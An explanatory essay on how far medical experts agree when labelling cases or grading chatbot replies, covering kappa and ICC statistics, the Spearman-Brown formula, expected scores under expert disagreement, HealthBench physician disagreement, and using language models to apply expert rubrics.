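Agreement among doctors varies widely with the question. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues asked 115 pathologists in eight US states to read 60 biopsies each, from a set of 240. Three leading breast pathologists had written the answer key, first working alone and then discussing the cases they disagreed on. The participants matched the key in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, and the published counts give a kappa of about 0.66. They matched it 96% of the time on invasive cancer but only 48% on atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it.

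The 75.3% depends on the mix of cases. Atypia made up 30% of the set but makes up only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice, so agreement would probably have been higher on an ordinary caseload. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (2024) selected more heavily for hard cases, so its results are a poor guide to agreement in routine work. It gave 13 British and Irish specialists ten biopsies on which local doctors had already failed to reach consensus.

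Psychiatrists have measured agreement for decades, because few of their diagnoses have a laboratory test. For *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), which tested a new edition of the American diagnostic manual, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions without knowing each other's conclusions. These are some of the kappas, combined across hospitals where more than one tested the diagnosis:

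| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depression | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

The combined figures hide large differences between hospitals. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

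Some of that disagreement could have arisen because patients told the two interviewers different things. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, removed this possibility by using written cases. They recruited 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, randomly assigned each doctor two of nine cases, and asked them to choose a diagnosis for each case from a list of 30. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, which gives an alpha of 0.48. Psychiatrists did not agree significantly more than trainees, and agreement did not improve with years of experience.

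Researchers describe the same numbers with different adjectives. In the DSM-5 trials, any kappa from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good". Bipolar disorder's 0.56 fell in that range, but it would be "moderate" on a widely used scale repeated in *Validity and reliability of the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025). Krippendorff treats an alpha below 0.67 as poor and requires 0.80 for acceptable agreement. Readers can ignore the adjective and look for the number, the statistic and the mix of cases.

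### What averaging can and can't fix

If single ratings are unreliable, the evaluator can average several. If the ICC for one rater is 0.25, a quarter of the variance in the ratings comes from real differences between the replies, and the other three quarters is noise from the raters. Averaging nine ratings doesn't change the variance from real differences but divides the noise variance by nine, as long as the raters' errors are independent. The ratio of real variance to noise changes from 1:3 to 3:1, so the reliability of the average is 0.75.

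The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability $R_k$ of an average of $k$ ratings when a single rating has reliability $r$:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Starting from 0.25, three raters reach 0.50, nine reach 0.75, and it takes 27 to reach 0.90.

A starting point of 0.25 is realistic when experts judge long conversations. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used language models to play both counsellor and client in 18 counselling sessions in Japanese. Fifteen counselling experts rated the transcripts from 1 to 5 on five scales. Four of the scales were adapted from a manual for motivational interviewing, a method that draws out a client's own reasons for change. Most of the experts had at least ten years' experience, but the researchers deliberately did not train them to use the scales consistently.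 On four of the five scales, the ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 for a single expert and between 0.79 and 0.84 for the average of all fifteen.

Those averages somewhat overstate reliability. They match what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for 15 raters, but each transcript received only eight to ten ratings. With nine raters, the formula gives 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues caution that the published averages do not directly estimate the reliability of the transcripts' scores.

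Reliability stayed low even after averaging on the fifth scale, which measured how well the counsellor responded to a client's arguments against changing. The ICC was 0.03 for one expert and 0.30 for the average. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so the experts had little to judge. By the formula, raising the ICC from 0.03 to 0.75 would take about 97 raters. The money would be better spent on writing sessions with more resistant clients.

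A reliable average can still be wrong, because averaging, like voting, does not remove errors that the raters share. Shared errors can even raise the ICC. If all ten doctors give higher marks to replies that sound confident, their shared preference shows up in the ICC as a real difference between the replies.

Kiuchi and colleagues also had four language models score every transcript three times. Each model scored empathy consistently across runs, with single-run ICCs between 0.84 and 0.93. But GPT-5.5's empathy ratings averaged about one point higher than the experts', on a scale that spans only four points. At least one of those two averages must be wrong, and neither the experts' ICC nor GPT-5.5's can show which.

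The same gap between agreement and correctness exists in ordinary diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives the example of fever, which clinicians can identify reliably even though patients with it don't all have the same disease. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence shows their expert panel predicts patients' outcomes better than the pathologists it graded. In two of Boberg and colleagues' nine cases, the most common answer differed from the diagnosis the case writers had established by consensus and independent review. In one, 41% of doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia, the writers' answer, so a key based on the most common answer would have marked the writers wrong.

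### The score another expert could expect

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, use a biased coin toss to work out how disagreement among experts affects scores. Suppose each expert independently picks the majority label for a case with probability $p$. If the answer key consists of majority labels, another expert of the same kind has an expected accuracy of $p$. On questions that divide doctors six to four, another equally competent doctor should expect to score about 60%.

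Someone who guesses by tossing a fair coin should expect to score 50%, so the expert's lead is only 10 points when $p$ is 0.6, compared with 40 points when $p$ is 0.9. A test needs many questions to distinguish an expert from a guesser if experts are divided on them.

Luck can hide the problem in a small test. An expert with $p = 0.6$ has a 17% chance of scoring 80% or more on ten questions, but less than a one in 50,000 chance of doing so on 100 questions.

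Disagreement has a larger effect on F1 when positive cases are rare. Let $m$ be the share of $N$ cases that the key marks positive. An expert who follows the majority with probability $p$ should correctly mark $mNp$ cases as positive, miss $mN(1-p)$, and raise $(1-m)N(1-p)$ false alarms. Putting these into the definition of F1 gives the formula of Elangovan and colleagues:

$$E(F_1) = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}$$

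With $p = 0.9$, the expected F1 is 0.90 if half the cases are positive, 0.64 if a tenth are, and 0.15 if one in a hundred is, even though the expert follows the majority equally often in all three tests. Anyone who didn't know how rare the condition was would take an F1 of 0.15 as a sign of incompetence. For macro-F1, the evaluator can apply the formula once with $m$ and once with $1 - m$, then average the results, which gives 0.79 when a tenth of the cases are positive. Both calculations assume that experts follow the majority as often on positive cases as on negative ones. The breast biopsy results suggest that this is often untrue.

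Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray, and their majority vote was the answer key. Three other radiologists and four language models then answered the same questions. The table shows the share of answers that matched the key for two of the nine findings, grouped by how many of the five original radiologists had voted with the majority.

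| Finding | Radiologists in the majority | X-rays | New radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| | 4 of 5 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| | 5 of 5 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| Tubes, pacemakers and other devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| | 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| | 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

Averaged across all the findings, the new radiologists matched the key 63% of the time when the original vote was three to two and 95% of the time when it was unanimous. Both figures are close to the coin-toss model's predictions.

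The results for devices show how cases that divide experts can hide a system's weakness. The radiologists led the two models by 26 percentage points on the 345 unanimous X-rays, but by only five to seven points on the 50 most disputed. On a test made up only of disputed X-rays, the models would have seemed nearly as good as the radiologists, and slightly better by F1.

The figures for an enlarged heart are less convincing. Gemini 3's overall F1 was 0.66, almost the same as the radiologists' 0.68, but on the unanimous X-rays it scored 0.35 to their 0.70. Elangovan and colleagues present this as a hidden gap between the model and the doctors, but only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few different answers would change the F1 scores a lot. The accuracy gap on the same X-rays was seven points, no larger than on the four-to-one cases.

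### A fresh panel and a fixed key

Elangovan and colleagues also write that when $p$ is 0.6, we should expect 60% accuracy from any classifier, human or machine. That holds for another expert of the same kind, but a system can do better by always giving the majority answer.

Suppose that 60% of all doctors would answer "today" to the chest-tightness message and the other 40% would answer "emergency department now". An evaluator picks five doctors at random and takes their majority vote. The vote comes out as "today" with probability

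$$10 \times 0.6^3 \times 0.4^2 + 5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.68$$

A chatbot that always answers "today" will therefore match a fresh panel 68% of the time. One more doctor, who answers "today" with probability 0.6, will match it only 54% of the time:

$$0.6 \times 0.68 + 0.4 \times 0.32 = 0.54$$

The doctor's figure is lower than the 60% in the coin-toss model because a panel of only five sometimes has a majority for the less common answer.

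The *attainable score* is the highest expected score against a reference standard, given how far the experts behind it disagree. For a fresh panel in this example, it is 68%. No system can expect to do better unless it has information about the particular doctors on the panel. The attainable score rises quickly as doctors agree more:

| Share of doctors who favour the commoner answer | Always giving the commoner answer | One more doctor |
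|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 54% |
| 80% | 94% | 77% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |

In every row, the chatbot outscores the doctor even though it has no more knowledge of chest pain. Scoring higher than individual doctors on a panel's answer key is therefore weak evidence of better medical judgment. An evaluator would have to test that judgment against a hidden fact. Elangovan and colleagues mention simulations in which models achieved an F1 of 67% and humans 57%, and suggest that chance variation could explain such results. Consistently choosing the more common answer could produce a similar gap, which would not shrink as the test got longer.

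These limits don't apply once the five doctors have voted and the evaluator has recorded the results. The key is then a fixed list, and a system can match all of it, including the answers that most doctors would reject. The published key might have been in its training data, or it might have learned the five doctors' habits from their other labels. On 500 questions that each divide doctors 60 to 40, a chatbot without such information should score about 68% against a new key, give or take two points for chance. A score of 85% would be a reason to look for a leak.

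A similar problem affects the human scores that evaluators publish for comparison. If panel members are graded against their own majority vote, each member's answer helps determine the key. In the 60-to-40 example, a member of the five-doctor panel would match the majority 70% of the time, while an equally good outside doctor would match it 54% of the time. In the breast biopsy study, the three panel members' first readings matched their final key 90.3% of the time, 15 points more than the participants' readings did. The panel members may well have been more skilled, but they also wrote the key. It is fairer to grade each member against the others' votes, or to recruit outside experts, as the researchers did for the CheXpert comparison.

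### Reporting scores by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend a separate score for each level of expert agreement whenever the experts don't score highly. For questions with two possible answers, they would not judge a model's quality from the overall score alone if that score is below 80%. The score for each level should come with the number of cases, the number of expert opinions per case and the share of positive answers in the answer key.

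An evaluator can measure agreement only by keeping the original votes. If two doctors disagree and a third decides the case, the third doctor's answer is one more opinion and doesn't make the label certain. If only one doctor labelled each case, the evaluator can't estimate how much experts would have agreed. Even five votes give only a rough estimate. Five doctors who each favour the same answer with probability 0.75 will still split three to two on about 35% of cases, so some cases with the most divided votes will be less contentious than they look.

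The score on unanimous cases is the best one for detecting a weak system, but it shouldn't be the only one published. Unanimous experts may share an error. Unanimous cases may also be the easiest, and a user with an ambiguous symptom needs good advice at least as much as one with an obvious emergency.

On divided questions, the evaluator can require less than an exact match. For the chest-tightness message, a chatbot could get credit for either answer the ten doctors gave, but not for "Monday". The evaluator would then publish two figures: how often the chatbot matched a unanimous panel, and how often, on divided questions, it gave an answer that no doctor had given.

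## Finding out why experts disagree

Six of the ten doctors answered "today" to the chest-tightness message and four answered "emergency department now", but we can't tell from the votes why they split. Perhaps the four assumed the tightness ended late on Friday night, and the six thought it ended in the afternoon. Perhaps the four took "emergency department now" to cover any hospital visit that day. They might send most patients to hospital, or they might have answered at the end of a long shift and would say "today" if asked again. They might also believe that catching one more heart attack justifies many wasted trips.

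Telling all ten doctors when the tightness ended would settle a disagreement about timing, but not one about how many wasted trips are acceptable. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They found that teams mostly check whether labellers agree, although problems that produce the same agreement figures can need different remedies. Some managers treat widespread disagreement as carelessness, reject the work and refuse to pay for it, but if the cause is a vague instruction, the replacement workers will disagree too.

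### Disagreement in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) looks for the causes of disagreement among 186 of the benchmark's physicians, who judged whether model replies met the 34 consensus criteria. They made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged against one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The researchers counted each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0, then divided the variance in these labels among three sources:

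| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician judged the reply | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share measures general harshness or leniency, a tendency to pass fewer or more replies than colleagues do. It is small, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. But harshness can still distort a comparison between chatbots. A variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in physicians' pass rates. If a different physician graded each of two equally good chatbots, the chatbots' pass rates could easily differ by nine percentage points.

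The criterion's share shows that replies meet some criteria more often than others, which isn't disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method. Physicians disagreed on 30% of cases when the criterion concerned seeking context and on 19% when it concerned hedging. The criteria could still have been vague, because the analysis only compares them with one another. If all 34 were equally vague, none of the disagreement would show up as an effect of the criterion.

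The remaining 81.8% is easy to mistake for unexplained disagreement. The statistical model has no separate term for the reply, so this remainder also includes differences between good and bad replies on which physicians agreed. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Two physicians who judge the same case differ about 22% of the time. A pair of labels that differ, 1 and 0, has an estimated variance of 0.5, and a matching pair has none. The average variance between physicians on the same case is therefore

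$$0.22 \times 0.5 = 0.11$$

The total variance is 0.18, so about 61% of it comes from physicians judging the same case differently. The other 39% comes from differences that physicians agree exist between cases. The criteria account for 15.8 points of that 39, so about 23 of the 81.8 points aren't disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas had little success predicting which cases would split experts. None of their 300 comparisons between medical specialties found a significant difference. When given a random pair of one split case and one unanimous case, a model that used features such as the reply's length and the criterion's wording identified the split case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers had reached 78% when predicting disagreement over photographs of diabetic eye disease, where a blurred or borderline image may signal the disagreement.

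Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians' judgments recorded whether the conversation left something uncertain, and why:

| What was uncertain | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only the medicine itself | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Nothing | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The chest-tightness message, with its missing hour, belongs in the top row. Unsettled medical evidence produced no extra disagreement, probably because the criteria concern the reply rather than the patient. Two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree on whether a reply stated that the evidence is unsettled.

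These categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas infer that most of it would remain even if the conversations were better written. Still, if physicians had split as rarely on cases with missing information as on cases with no uncertainty, there would have been about 500 fewer splits out of roughly 1,640, a drop of about 30%. That is probably an upper estimate, because the comparison didn't hold the criteria constant. A conversation with missing details is more likely to come with a criterion about asking for them, and physicians disagreed most about criteria of that kind. An evaluator could measure the effect of missing information by writing each conversation with and without the missing facts and grading replies to both versions on the same criteria.

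In 94.1% of cases only two physicians judged the reply, so a disagreement doesn't show whether one of them had an unusual view or the whole profession is divided. No physician judged the same case twice, so we also can't tell whether physicians who disagreed held lasting opinions or might have decided differently a day later.

### Asking the same expert twice

Retesting can separate lasting differences between doctors from inconsistency within each doctor. The evaluator waits until the doctors have forgotten their answers, then has them label some of the cases again. If the two readings are independent, the share of disagreement that comes from inconsistency is

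$$\frac{\text{how often a doctor contradicts their own earlier label}}{\text{how often two doctors contradict each other}}$$

Suppose two doctors disagree on 22% of cases, and each changes 11% of their own labels when labeling the same cases again on another day. Then half of the disagreement comes from day-to-day variation in each doctor's labels, and half from lasting differences between the doctors.

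Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, ran such a test with pathologists in eight US states, who read the same 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. According to a summary in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (an early form that hasn't spread into surrounding tissue), and only 53% for atypia. Jackson and colleagues found that different pathologists agreed with each other on atypia at a similar rate. Most of the disagreement over atypia may therefore come from borderline slides that the same person could read either way, rather than from pathologists using different standards.

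Borgohain and Mariathas use the atypia result to suggest that inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of HealthBench's unexplained remainder. That range is a guess, since it applies a result from the hardest category in pathology to the grading of chatbot replies.

Results from outside medicine differ widely. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged on a five-point scale how similar two AI responses were. When a pair reappeared later in the opposite order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet the raters agreed only weakly with one another about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. They seem to have had steady but different ideas of what "similar" meant. (A tolerance of one point is generous on a scale that spans four.)

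*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for two people who scored how subjective 250 texts were. Their second-round scores correlated with each other at 0.68, but with their own first-round scores at only 0.58 and 0.42. Both raters had probably changed how they used the scale, and in the same direction, so it would have been a mistake to treat their first scores as two settled points of view.

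Few researchers test raters against themselves. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in a library of language-processing research, of which 56 reported such a test. One of their interviewees doubted that anyone had ever done one. Medical researchers have hardly studied the question more systematically. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of unwanted variation in doctors' judgments, found 14 relevant studies after a search that produced about 2,000 records.

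### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Interviews can show the reasons for a lasting disagreement, which retesting can't. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute joint training session, each psychiatrist independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for how clearly the reply conveyed an AI's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Across all eight qualities it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance came from real differences between replies.

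Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most where safety mattered most. Ratings deviated from one another's average by about 0.60 points on replies that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, by 0.57 on replies about self-harm, and by 0.46 on replies about ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but modest, at 0.14 points, and the psychiatrists disagreed substantially on every topic.

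In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B looked for empathy and practical next steps, since a cold reply might drive the user away. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot has no access to.

The three experts differed most about how a reply should state its limits. C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. C therefore gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while A's average was 3.8. Of the 170 replies that A scored 4, C scored 163 a 2, a pattern that tiredness or carelessness would not produce.

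Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that more training wouldn't resolve it. Their evidence supports this well for the statement of limits but less well for the other qualities. Each outlook was held by only one expert, so it could be a personal habit rather than a school of thought. The interviews took place after the ratings, and the experts may have described their reasoning as tidier than it was. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement on the other qualities could come from individual experts rating inconsistently.

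Agreement on the statement of limits was worse than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20), which Jafari and colleagues interpret as some raters scoring high when others scored low. But a consistent difference in harshness between raters would be enough to produce a negative value. If one rater gave every reply a 4, another gave every reply a 3 and a third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater would be responding to any reply in the opposite way from the others.

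The researchers also argue that C's outlook was coherent because C gave the highest ratings for potential harm as well as low ratings for quality. But they describe 5 as the best score on all eight scales. If that holds for the harm scales, C's high ratings mean that C considered the replies safer than the other two did, which doesn't fit the outlook the researchers describe.

### Better agreement on narrower criteria

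Other researchers got much higher agreement on replies about mental health by asking narrower questions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied replies to users with delusions or hallucinations. With help from three psychologists and two psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validates the delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. They tried these on three sample messages and refined the ones that raters applied differently. Two raters then each judged 64 replies against all seven criteria and reached a kappa of 0.80.

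The two raters had no clinical training, so their agreement isn't evidence that psychiatrists would agree about what makes a good reply. It shows that people can apply the criteria consistently when the clinicians who helped write them have already decided what a good reply is. One criterion counts any practical advice beyond a referral as a fault, but the psychiatrists' rubric rewarded practical next steps, and Expert B considered them one of the most important parts of a reply. Expert B could agree with both raters that a reply contained advice and still object to marking it down.

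*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison with the three psychiatrists, because its raters were clinicians and its subject was suicide. Six licensed clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a language model playing a user. Three of them rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, including whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. Their answers to 30 specific items on a form determined the ratings. Alpha was 0.77, and all three raters agreed on 75% of the ratings.

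Clinicians can therefore agree about replies to suicidal users, at least under favourable conditions. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and may have shared its habits and its policies on risk. They also trained together and received feedback between rounds. When they disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A single item can cause this, because the rating for each aspect depends on the most serious fault. A clinician who thinks a reply needed to include a crisis number, and didn't, has to put it in the worst category, even if a colleague who considers the number unnecessary finds no fault with it.

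The same approach could clarify the psychiatrists' dispute about limits. An evaluator could replace the five-point scale with two criteria, "tells the user that it is an AI and not a professional" and "suggests professional help". A and C would probably agree on whether each reply met them. They would still disagree about how many points each criterion deserves, but they could argue about that once, while writing the rubric, instead of in 360 ratings.

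### Why identity mattered in one study and not the other

The two main findings appear to conflict. In HealthBench, which physician judged a reply explains only 2.4% of the variance, but among the psychiatrists, the most lenient and the strictest were 1.7 points apart on the statement of limits.

The scale probably accounts for part of the difference. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for personal habits, such as never giving a 5. But five-point scales don't always produce poor agreement. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers used a five-point scale to score answers to questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer. The ICC for their averaged scores was 0.96 for accuracy and 0.74 for clarity, which by the Spearman-Brown formula implies about 0.89 and 0.48 for a single reviewer. In *Toward safer digital sexual health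 communication*, two specialists rated answers about sexually transmitted infections and reached single-rater ICCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

Raters seem to agree less where their profession has no settled answer. *Intelligence without intuition*, a study of AI advice on low-back pain, reports an overall ICC of 0.12 among physiotherapy raters. The ICC was 0.00 for conceptual reasoning, even though that quality had the most explicit instructions. The study suggests that physiotherapists' lack of consensus about treating back pain may explain the low agreement. Clear instructions therefore don't guarantee agreement, though raters can still agree when they use a five-point scale. To isolate the scale's effect, the same doctors would have to judge the same replies with and without it.

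The number of raters matters too. One person with C's standards would have little effect on an average across 186 physicians, but makes up a third of a panel of three. HealthBench's 2.4% also reflects only differences in overall harshness. A physician who is strict about disclaimers and relaxed about everything else could have an ordinary pass rate. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, it accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variance previously attributed to the criterion. That is roughly 8% of the total variance, three times the share for overall harshness. One would expect different outlooks to show up in this term.

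The most important difference between the studies is probably how their criteria were chosen. Most of the clinicians asked had already agreed that HealthBench's consensus criteria were relevant, so many disputes about what a reply should do never reached the graders. Jafari and colleagues' rubric left the psychiatrists to decide for themselves what counted as an adequate statement of limits. Both studies can be right, because doctors' standards can differ a lot when a rubric leaves the standard open, even though their general harshness differs little when they apply criteria chosen for broad support.

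### Matching the remedy to the cause

Before changing a test, an evaluator can take a few dozen cases on which the doctors disagreed and ask them what they assumed, how they interpreted the criterion and what would change their minds. A few weeks later, the doctors can label the same cases again.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Doctors agree once they receive the missing facts | Add the context |
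| Vague criterion | Doctors explain the criterion differently | Split it up or add a threshold |
| Harsh or lenient raters | Pass rates differ on the same replies | Add raters, and have each of them grade every system |
| Day-to-day variation | Doctors contradict their own earlier labels | Retest raters and average more ratings |
| Different outlooks | Doctors keep their answers and can state the rule behind them | Keep the spread of labels or publish separate keys |

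Adding context can change what the test measures. If the message stated that the tightness ended at 3 p.m. on Friday, the doctors might all answer "today", but the test would no longer show how a chatbot handles a user who leaves out the hour. An evaluator who wants to test that should keep the message as it is and have the doctors judge whether the reply asks what time the tightness ended. They may agree on this even if they disagree about the urgency.

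Sharpening a criterion can also change what it measures. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team switched from labelling single sentences to labelling longer passages because they expected better agreement. A remark that a lawyer made three times then counted only once, although the researcher thought repetition was part of how such remarks influence listeners.

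Differences in harshness between experts are hard to correct because they vary from case to case. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged AI responses that four language models had also assessed. Where all four models approved, the stricter clinician accepted 74% of the responses and the more lenient one 84%. Where the models were divided or only three approved, the stricter clinician accepted at most a third, and the lenient one between half and two-thirds. Subtracting the same number of points from every lenient rating would correct too much where all four models approved and too little elsewhere.

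Adding raters reduces random variation, though sometimes slowly. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* reports a reliability (ICC) of 0.11 for one clinician's ratings and 0.38 for the average of five. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.75 would take about 25 clinicians. If raters disagree because their outlooks differ, adding more of them only gives a steadier average of two standards.

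For such disputes, the evaluator can write one key for each outlook. One key would require a chatbot to identify itself as an AI, as C wanted, and the other would accept a referral to a professional, as A did. A buyer needs to settle the dispute only if different chatbots score best under the two keys. Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to declare their approach before rating, which would also guard against explanations invented afterwards.

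### Keeping the disagreement or merging it

Some researchers would keep every label, even after the evaluator has fixed the messages and criteria. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. She argues that people usually give their best judgment and that sometimes several answers are correct. Grading against only the majority's answer would then count the other correct answers as wrong.

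Jafari and colleagues add that an average can represent nobody's opinion. If A gives a reply 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, a score neither would defend. This is a good objection to averaging when raters are measuring different things, as A and C were when one looked for a referral and the other for a disclaimer. When raters are measuring the same thing, an average that matches none of their scores may still be the best estimate, as with the mean of several thermometer readings.

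The usual reply is that a deployed system must still give one answer. The user with chest tightness has to either go to hospital or wait for an appointment, even if the two options are weighted 40% and 60%. Three of the ten researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but still needed a single label for the next stage of their work.

That reply shows that someone must eventually choose an answer, but it doesn't justify discarding the votes before then. Suppose all ten doctors know when the tightness ended, and six still say "today" while four say "emergency department now". A developer who follows the majority will have the chatbot say "today", while one who recommends the emergency department whenever at least 30% of doctors would do so will have it say "emergency department now". The answer depends on how the developer weighs a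 missed heart attack against an unnecessary trip. If the votes are on record, other people can see that choice and dispute it.

Keeping every label also has a weakness, because some of the disagreement isn't worth preserving. If two of the four doctors who chose the emergency department misread the options and another was exhausted, an answer key that records 40% support for that choice overstates how many doctors hold that view. The evaluator should look for mistakes, vague wording and inconsistency before treating the remaining disagreement as legitimate.

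Sometimes one reply can accommodate the disagreement. "Go to hospital now if the tightness ended less than 12 hours ago, and otherwise see a doctor today" would satisfy doctors who differed only because they made different assumptions about when the tightness ended, but not those who disagree about acceptable risk. For a service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose approach suits its users. A general chatbot can't weight experts this way, because its next user might be casually curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. When experts still disagree widely, Jafari and colleagues recommend that the system behave more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person.

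## Using a language model to apply the experts' criteria

Once the ten doctors have agreed on a rubric for the chest-tightness message, someone has to apply it to every chatbot's reply, and again whenever a developer releases a new version. Evaluators usually use a language model as the grader. Before trusting its scores, they need to know how often its decisions match those the doctors would have made.

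### Why experts write the criteria and a model applies them

The main reason to have a language model apply the experts' criteria is cost. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of software that turns recorded consultations into updates to a patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 clinical encounters, at about 18 minutes and $29.50 per rubric. Comparing the versions then took more than 216,000 scores. Even at one minute per score, clinicians would have needed 3,600 hours, at a cost of $360,000.

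A model can also write the criteria, for about two cents per rubric in this study. To compare the model's rubrics with clinicians' rubrics, Shah and colleagues used each one to rank ten drafts of the same note. They measured agreement between the rankings using Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For the first four versions of the software, the rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other (0.47 to 0.57) than with those from the model's rubrics (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three, the model's rankings agreed with the clinicians' at least as well (0.42 to 0.46) as the clinicians' agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43).

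Shah and colleagues, whose study was funded by the software's maker, attribute the reversal partly to better model-written rubrics. But the model apparently wrote one rubric per encounter, so its rubrics did not change between versions. About two-thirds of the reversal came from lower agreement among the clinicians' rubrics, as the notes improved and the notes' scores bunched near the top. A model also did all the scoring, so these figures compare rubric writers and do not test the model's grading.

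*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to have experts write the criteria. Three models were asked to pick out incomplete answers among 540 replies to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had marked the omissions. Even when the models first wrote a checklist for each question, they separated complete from incomplete answers no better than chance. Across the whole study, when a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. Another model compared the reasons, so this figure also depends on a model grader. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen, while the model's was a missing warning about pre-eclampsia. Models stronger than GPT-5 Mini, the best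 of the three, may do better.

### Comparing the grader with the experts

The usual check has three steps:

1. At least two experts independently grade a sample of replies.
2. The model grades the same replies without seeing the experts' decisions.
3. The evaluator calculates how well the model agrees with the experts and how well the experts agree with one another.

If a language model agrees with experts as well as experts agree with one another, evaluators usually conclude that it can stand in for an expert. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) relied on this reasoning in *Does the Citation Matter?* when they graded the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. They had 41,180 HealthBench criteria to apply and no clinicians on their team, so they used GPT-4.1, after confirming on 3,000 examples that it agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one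 another.
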